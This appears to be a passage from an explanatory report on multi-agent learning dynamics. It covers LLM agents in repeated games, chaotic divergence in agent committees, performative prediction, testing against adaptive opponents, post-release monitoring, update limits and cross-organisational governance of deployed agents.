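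Continual learning also removes conditions that many convergence results rely on, such as the shrinking step sizes in Possnig's theorems and the fading exploration in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. An agent that must keep tracking a changing world can use neither. Some methods converge with constant step sizes, but usually only if the other agents use a compatible learning rule.

Some systems would remain stable even if continual learning became widespread. For example, two code-completion tools used by different programmers have almost no effect on each other's rewards. Agents that do affect each other may be playing a potential game, in which small learning steps lead them to settle. The advice is riskiest where agents' interests conflict and no one controls all the learning rules, as in many markets.

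### Repeated games between language models

In repeated games between language models, individual agents can keep switching actions even when the average across all agents is stable. For example, if half of a large group starts with action A, half starts with action B, and every agent switches each round, the share playing A stays at 50%.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied individual agents running four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Each game appeared in six settings, such as business or international relations, and the study collected 19,200 plays in total.

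In half of the plays, each agent could send a one-sentence message before every round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not change the payoffs or bind the sender. On average, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, but messages significantly increased switching in five.

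Without messages, switching rates differed widely between models. Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%, while the rates for Gemma and Falcon ranged from 13% to 54% depending on the game. Random choice cannot explain the highest rates, because an agent that plays A with a fixed probability p, independently each round, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Among the Qwen agents, 91.5% switched after every round.

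This alternation is not a cycle of best responses either. In the game Harmony, A gives a higher reward than B whatever the other player does, so gradient learners would settle on A. Without messages, Qwen instead switched 99.8% of the time. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last action, but they could not test this because they did not vary how the prompt presented past rounds.

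Adding the partner's latest message to an otherwise identical prompt lowered Qwen's expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points. Adding unrelated text lowered it by 7.4 points, so part of the effect came from the extra text rather than the message's content. The experiment covered only small models and ran for only ten rounds, too few to distinguish a permanent cycle from a slow start.

### Regret and equilibrium

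Agents that keep playing the same way are not necessarily at an equilibrium. Messages made agents play A more often in all four games. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium in Harmony and the Stag Hunt, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A means cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the players would punish defection, and a record of steady cooperation does not show whether they would.

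Another way to judge the agents is by regret, the shortfall from the best fixed action. Most Qwen pairs that alternated in Harmony did so in step, both playing A and then both playing B. Each agent earned 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. Always playing A against the same opposing moves would have averaged 4, so each agent's regret was 1.5 per round. A no-regret learner would reduce its regret per round towards zero.

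In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, regret is lower for the worse outcome. Two agents that switch together between cooperating and defecting average 2 each. Always defecting against the same moves would average 3, so each agent's regret is 1. If both cooperate in every round, they earn 3 each, but either could have earned 5 by always defecting, so their regret is 2. Messages that produce steady cooperation can therefore raise both payoffs and regret.

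An agent's prompt may also affect how its regret changes over time. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) investigates this in repeated routing games, building on work on regret by Park and colleagues (2024). It compares prompts that list only the agent's own past actions with prompts that also list other agents' actions, and prompts that report payoffs with prompts that report regret. The developer who formats the history therefore helps determine the learning rule, even without changing the model's weights.

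*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives more reason to expect equilibrium. It argues that agents will eventually play as in a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if they update their beliefs about their opponents by Bayes' rule and learn to respond optimally to those beliefs. This need not conflict with the impossibility theorem for uncoupled dynamics, because these agents use the history of play and the theorem covers only rules based on the current joint policy.

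The argument applies to real models only if they meet its conditions. Bayesian updating cannot lead an agent to expect a strategy that its initial beliefs rule out, and its opponent may be learning in a way it never considered. The argument also puts no limit on how long "eventually" might be. The paper's experiments use one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against copies of itself in five games, so they provide little evidence about agents from different developers.

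### Noise, sensitivity and chaos

Language-model agents can behave differently from one run to the next for reasons unrelated to learning. A model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) notes that even then, a single model's output can change because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

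In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents, all running the small model Qwen2.5-7B, discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. They removed random variation, so exact repeats on a fixed computer setup gave identical results. When they reworded or reformatted the question without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences moved apart over the rounds and the final decision often changed. Decisions were often less sensitive to wording when the agents judged the question once without discussion, so discussion seems to amplify an existing sensitivity to prompts.

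A related study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), found one way for small differences to spread. The researchers slightly altered a model's internal state while it was writing. The alterations changed the text that followed in 11.8% of cases where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied, and in none where one token was far ahead. The researchers then let the discussion continue from 15 of the changed texts. All 15 transcripts remained different, but only three ended in a different decision.

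Agents can also change each other's behaviour without adapting to each other. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for 200 rounds. One category made up about 4% of each copy's output when it ran alone and about 25% when it received messages from the other. Recorded messages from a third copy had nearly the same effect, so the change did not require the sender to respond.

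As of early 2025, there were no known reports of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. The committee experiments come closest to providing one. Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero. On one health-policy question, repeated runs with identical prompts moved apart at estimated rates of 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the mix of models and roles. Giving committees a shorter memory of past arguments reduced the rate in all four scenarios tested.

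These rates resemble Lyapunov exponents, but Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. Over the 17 rounds used for the estimate, the highest rate multiplies the distance between runs by about five and the lowest by about 1.5. Growth that small is hard to distinguish from a steady drift. The commercial runs also contain noise that the researchers could not remove. The committee members had no separate payoffs and did not update their weights, so the divergence between their runs is not evidence that self-interested learners fail to converge.

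## What can be predicted and tested about a deployed system

Before release, a developer can run an agent against other agents and measure how well it does. This measures one policy's performance against a sample of other policies at one time. If the other agents keep learning, the score can change even if the tested agent does not.

### How a test result goes out of date

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that plays the row role in matching pennies. It tests three policies against column players who currently show heads 70% of the time, then freezes one policy and releases it. The column players keep learning until they play best responses to it.

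| Frozen policy | Average score in the test | Average score after the others adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Always heads** | 0.4 | −1 |
| **Heads 60% of the time** | 0.08 | −0.2 |
| **Heads 50% of the time** | 0 | 0 |

The test measures all three policies correctly, but their ranking reverses after release. The policy that gains most from the column players' habit also gives them the strongest reason to drop it. If the column players use gradient learning with a step size of 0.05, the advantage of always showing heads disappears after two updates, while the 60% policy keeps its smaller advantage for ten updates.

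Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this kind of change endogenous non-stationarity. It occurs when people, institutions or other programs adapt to a released policy and thereby change the transitions or rewards that the released agent faces. For example, when car insurers set premiums from monitored driving, customers may drive differently, so the insurers' earlier data no longer describe how their customers drive.

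An agent's problem can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as seasonal demand. To separate these changes from the ones the agent causes, a company could release its agent in some markets and hold it back in others. If conditions change equally in both, the agent is probably not responsible. This comparison fails if the same competitors operate in all the markets and carry what they learn from one to another.

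Trivedi and colleagues also argue that optimisation by one party undermines itself, because the more aggressively a policy exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and remove them. This is true of the three policies in the table, but it depends on the agents having opposed interests. Suppose two agents each earn 10 when they choose the same one of two actions, and one agent has a frozen policy that always chooses the first. It scores 5 on average in a test against partners who choose both actions equally often, and 10 once they have learned to match it. A snapshot test can therefore underestimate a policy's later performance as well as overestimate it.

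### Predictors that change what they predict

A developer could try to forecast how others will respond and allow for it, but Trivedi and colleagues object that others may respond to the forecast too. Some forecasts still remain correct after everyone has acted on them, and the practical question is whether repeated retraining leads to one.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies this question in a setting where several firms predict the same quantity. The firms could be hedge funds that forecast a price and then move it by trading on their forecasts. Each firm's model is a set of weights on the available data, and the weights add up to 1. When firms put more weight on one type of data, their trading weakens the link between that data and the price. A firm's influence, λ, measures how strongly its model weakens this link, and might reflect its capital. In every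 round, each firm adjusts its weights to reduce its error on the latest data, using the multiplicative weights algorithm with a fixed learning rate.

A set of models is performatively stable if each one is the best predictor of the data they all produce together. Piliouras and Yu prove that their setting has exactly one such set if no type of data is redundant, and that this set also minimises the firms' total error. Under some technical conditions, retraining converges to this set if the learning rates are small enough relative to the firms' influence.

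But they also prove that with two types of data that are not too strongly correlated, and any fixed learning rate shared by all firms, the system becomes Li–Yorke chaotic once the firms' total influence, L, is large enough. Total influence can grow because one firm becomes very large or because more firms join.

Their simulation shows how close the two outcomes can be. The stable weight on the first type of data is 0.7. If all firms have the same model and it is slightly off, each round multiplies the deviation by

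1 − 4.2η(1 + L)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that η is 0.05 and every firm has an influence of 1. With eight firms, the factor is −0.89, so the models overshoot each time but settle. With nine, it is −1.1, and each overshoot is larger than the last. Piliouras and Yu simulated the system with L at 14 and found chaotic weights and chaotic prediction errors. The weights also behaved chaotically when the firms estimated their gradients from small samples.

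The chaos theorem assumes that all firms start with the same model, as in the earlier autobidding example. That assumption matters less here because the firms fit the same data, so differences between their models shrink every round at this learning rate. A test with eight firms would therefore correctly find that the system settles, but the result would no longer apply once a ninth firm entered with the same software.

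### What remains predictable

Several kinds of prediction do not require the agents to settle, but each needs different information.

| Prediction | What must hold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour over a short horizon** | The forecaster knows the policies and learning rules precisely, or knows a limit on how far the policies can move | Everything after the horizon |
| **How long a tested solution survives** | The agent is frozen, and the others change slowly and only between episodes | Whether the solution lasts longer than the guaranteed time |
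| **The region or cycle that play approaches** | The forecaster knows every player's preferences, and the agents use a learning rule that the theory covers | When the agents will get there, and how noise affects them |
| **Time averages** | All agents have low regret; for averages near a Nash equilibrium, the game must also be a two-player zero-sum game | What the agents are doing now, and how widely payoffs vary |
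| **Total welfare** | The market and the bidding rules fit the theorem | How the agents share the total, and effects on outsiders |

Better measurement extends forecasts of chaotic learners only slightly. Regions, cycles and averages are hard to predict in a market of competing firms because no firm knows the others' payoffs or learning rules. The welfare guarantee for autobidding has the advantage that it doesn't depend on which path the bids take.

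In *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, Malenfant (2026) derives limits that require only a cap on how far the other agents' policies move at each update, without knowledge of their payoffs or learning rules. Suppose a frozen agent works alongside one other agent in episodes of at most ten steps. The other agent updates only between episodes, and no update changes the probability of any set of actions by more than 0.001. Each update can then change the probability of any result of an episode by at most 10 × 0.001, or one percentage point. If the frozen agent succeeded 80% of the time in testing, its success rate must still be at least 75% after five updates.

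Malenfant's main result is about how the agent succeeds. Take some pattern of steps, such as handing over a parcel at a particular door. Its coverage is the share of successful episodes in which the pattern appears. If coverage was 95% in the test and the developer needs at least 85%, the margin is 0.10. The pattern is certain to keep the required coverage for at least this many updates:

(margin × success rate) / (steps per episode × largest change per update) = (0.10 × 0.8) / (10 × 0.001) = 8

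The formula includes the success rate because coverage counts only successful episodes. When 80% of episodes succeed, a change affecting 1% of all episodes can affect 1.25% of the successful ones. If only 8% had succeeded, the formula would give 0.8, which is too low to guarantee survival for even one update.

The guarantee can cover far fewer updates than the pattern survives. In one of Malenfant's examples, the other agent chooses between a route that contains the pattern and a bypass that gives it a higher reward. Suppose the bypass's reward is higher by 1, the agent starts on the first route 90% of the time, and the developer needs it there at least 80% of the time. With exact gradient ascent and a learning rate of 0.1, the guarantee covers eight updates, but coverage falls below 80% only after about 68. A learning rate ten times smaller makes both figures about ten times larger. If the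 other agent had no reason to prefer the bypass, the pattern might survive forever.

The cap on each update is the hardest condition to check. Gradient learners with small steps can meet it, but language-model agents may not, since a single edit to their instructions can change their behaviour sharply. A company can limit its own agents' updates but cannot directly verify that a competitor does too. The bound also assumes that the other agents do not adapt within an episode and that the state includes any memory they carry between episodes.

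### Testing against agents that learn

Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation static if its test cases do not depend on the policy under test. Adding more opponents does not make a static test dynamic. If a thousand column players each show heads 70% of the time, a policy that always plays heads would score 0.4 against every one of them. In a dynamic evaluation, the other agents update in response to the tested policy. Against column players who learn at the rate used above, that policy would have a negative score after three updates.

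A dynamic test requires more decisions. The tester must choose how the other agents learn, how far each one tries to anticipate the rest, what kind of equilibrium the score refers to, and how to compare scores from different runs. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing approach meets all their requirements. They ask whether agents in simulated populations, such as those in Melting Pot, respond as real ones would. Records from a live product have a different weakness, since they show only how others responded to the old policy.

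The main gap in such tests is the behaviour of competitors. A company can test its agent against several learning rules and report the worst result. This would reveal a policy that any simple learner can exploit, but not a weakness that can be found only with a competitor's private method. The test also needs to run long enough for the other agents to adapt, or it is little better than a static test.

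Repeating the test with different random seeds and starting policies can show that the same agents sometimes reach different outcomes. Rare failures are easy to miss. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of not appearing in any of 20. Starting two runs from nearly identical policies, with the same random draws, also tests for chaos, as described earlier.

The tester should also vary the update rate, the exploration rate and the number of agents, because a system may behave well on one side of a threshold and badly on the other. In the Stag Hunt example, a tester who slowly raised the exploration rate and then lowered it again would find that the hunters do not go back to hunting stag. These tests can find only thresholds within the range of values they cover.

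Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend starting with a few agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and gradually making the test more realistic. They also suggest introducing faults, such as delayed replies or corrupted messages, to see whether the system stops them from spreading. This order is sensible, but success with one number of agents is weak evidence that the system will work with more, as the ninth firm in the prediction example shows. Reid and colleagues also describe a wide gap between what evaluators test and what happens in use. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, so existing tests rely on simplified simulations.

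### Monitoring drift after release

A company can detect changes in its own agent by saving copies of the policy and comparing their choices in a fixed set of situations. This works even when average reward stays constant, as it can when the learners' policies cycle. The company can't do the same with competitors' agents, because it sees only the actions they take in the situations that happen to arise.

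An operator can regularly send out a frozen agent, whose policy does not change, as a probe. Any change in its results must then come from the other agents, the rest of the environment or chance. The probe can't show which of these is responsible, or whether the other agents are still learning.

The probe's usefulness also depends on what the company measures with it. Malenfant compared two warning signals in a simulated control task: falling reward, and falling coverage of the states from which the system would stay within safe limits. When falling reward triggered the intervention, the average reward was 0.458, no better than the 0.460 without any intervention. When falling coverage triggered it, the average was 0.994, almost the same as with an ideal trigger. The benefit was much smaller in an image-recognition task, where the coverage trigger scored 0.950 and a trigger based on accuracy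 scored 0.938.

Neither of these tasks contained other learning agents. In a third experiment, agents had to coordinate on a route while their partners learned. Falling coverage predicted failures with an old partner better than falling reward did. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only eight pairings and because Malenfant chose this measure after the planned one had performed worse than falling reward.

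Coverage also misses some failures. Suppose every successful delivery still passes through the same door, but far fewer deliveries succeed because the other agent now often blocks the corridor behind that door. Coverage would still be 100%, so a monitor has to track the success rate as well.

Precise monitoring can require many probe episodes. When 80% of episodes succeed, Malenfant's theorem requires about 2,200 to estimate coverage to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If competitors update every two hours, the company would need to run about 19 episodes a minute to finish before the next update. The theorem covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice. Any remaining measurement error still uses up part of the margin that protects against changes in the other agents.

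### Limiting and staggering updates

As well as watching for instability, a company or regulator can try to prevent it by controlling updates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting the size and frequency of learning updates for the most important systems. It also mentions controlling whether updates happen at the same time and limiting how many agents interact, perhaps by charging more when a system is crowded.

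Smaller updates keep short-term predictions accurate for longer and can prevent overshooting, though in matching pennies they slow the cycle without stopping it. A fixed limit on each firm's learning rate may not be enough as the number of firms grows. In the prediction example, halving the learning rate to 0.025 raises the largest stable number of firms from eight to eighteen. A regulator would have to tighten the limit whenever the firms' total influence increased.

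Staggering updates can help even when each update stays the same size. Suppose 14 firms in the prediction example use a learning rate of 0.05. Small disturbances grow if all the firms retrain together, but die out if only one firm retrains each round. Each firm can then respond to the changes the others have already made, although it retrains only once every 14 rounds. In matching pennies, taking turns stops gradient learners from spiralling outwards, but they still circle the equilibrium.

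Reid and colleagues suggest a different measure, mandatory delays before agents' transactions take effect, to slow feedback loops and give people time to intervene. These delays can backfire if agents keep updating while their earlier decisions are pending, because they may correct the same error several times. In the prediction example, suppose all firms retrain every round at a rate of 0.05, but each retrained model comes into use one round late. The system can then support only four firms instead of eight. A delay is safer if agents also have to wait for the results before they update again.

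All these measures work only if enough firms adopt them. One firm will not stabilise a market by retraining cautiously or waiting its turn if the others have enough influence to overshoot on their own.

### Freezing, retesting and rolling back

Freezing a policy makes a test reproducible and stops the agent from contributing further updates to a cycle. But the test result can still become invalid, as it did for the three frozen policies in matching pennies, so a company needs rules for when to retest.

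The company could set a time limit based on the survival bound, if it can justify its assumption about how quickly others change. Other triggers could include a shift in the probe's results, a new competitor, or news that a competitor has replaced its model. A time limit can help with changes that monitoring misses, but it may come too late if another agent changes abruptly. Triggers based on data can let the company respond sooner, but only to changes it measures.

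Each retest needs an up-to-date sample of the other agents. If the company reuses the opponents from the first test, a frozen policy will get the same score, apart from random variation, however much the market has changed.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses set limits. A pause in trading helped end the 2010 flash crash. But restoring one agent's earlier policy does not reset the other agents. If column players have switched to tails, a restored policy of always playing heads scores −1 instead of the original 0.4. A company should therefore also test its fallback policy against current opponents, including ones that adapt to it.

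### Governance across organisations

Many of these measures require information or authority that no single company has. The framework by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments of language-model agents by how much governance the agents share. It distinguishes three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as in an internal claims-processing system.
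- **Federated governance:** several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

Under singular governance, one organisation can test all its agents together, stagger their updates and stop them all if necessary. Under federated governance, each organisation still controls its own agents, but usually cannot inspect the others' designs or combine its records with theirs. Reid and colleagues propose that the shared agreement should require joint evaluations, in which all participants test their agents together in a common environment. This would reduce the guesswork about how competitors' agents learn, since the actual agents would be in the test. The results would apply only to the versions tested, so the agreement would also need to specify which updates require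 another test.

The operator of a shared environment can also monitor all participants at once. In an example from Reid and colleagues, consumer agents all switch to the cheapest provider, which then raises its price, so they all switch to the next one. Each provider would see only a sudden rise or fall in demand, while the operator could see the whole cycle and limit the rate of switching. Reid and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers, which slow or pause activity in stages when a measure crosses a threshold.

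Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact thresholds of circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents cannot exploit them. This would also make it harder for companies to test how their agents behave when a pause begins. An operator could reduce this problem by running pauses in the joint tests without revealing the live settings.

Monitoring for harmful but stable outcomes is harder. Reid and colleagues recommend watching for coordinated price rises among sellers, and in one example the marketplace suspends the agents involved. Prices can also rise together because costs have increased, so the marketplace should have other evidence before suspending an agent. Sellers may have little reason to volunteer that evidence, because they profit from the high prices. Reid and colleagues therefore say that the shared agreement should make the controls on individual agents compulsory.

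Hammond and colleagues recommend new kinds of documentation for systems that keep learning. A model card describes how developers made a single model, how well it performs and what it is for, and is normally written for a model that no longer changes. A reward report documents an agent that continues to learn after release. Ecosystem graphs record how models, datasets and products depend on one another. These documents could help an investigator find out which agents changed and which others were exposed to the change, but the investigator could not predict the outcome from them alone.

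Evaluations already inform some regulation, and Hammond and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act as an example. They argue that evaluations of several agents together could play a similar role, but note that developers may be reluctant to share commercially sensitive systems. Governments could help arrange joint testing, for instance through AI safety institutes.

Liability is also unresolved. Legal responsibility often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care to prevent a harm. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. A developer whose own tests had shown two learning agents cycling would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. When several agents contribute to a harm, it may also be unclear how to divide responsibility. Joint and several liability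 could help, because it lets an injured party recover the full loss from any one of those responsible.

An open environment may have no operator to require a joint test, collect records or pause the system. Reid and colleagues say participants can voluntarily adopt common standards and build public infrastructure to support them. Where these are missing, they recommend that an organisation distrust unknown agents by default, verify each interaction and restrict what its own agent can do. Those restrictions can limit the damage from a bad interaction, but the organisation still can't control how the other agents learn.
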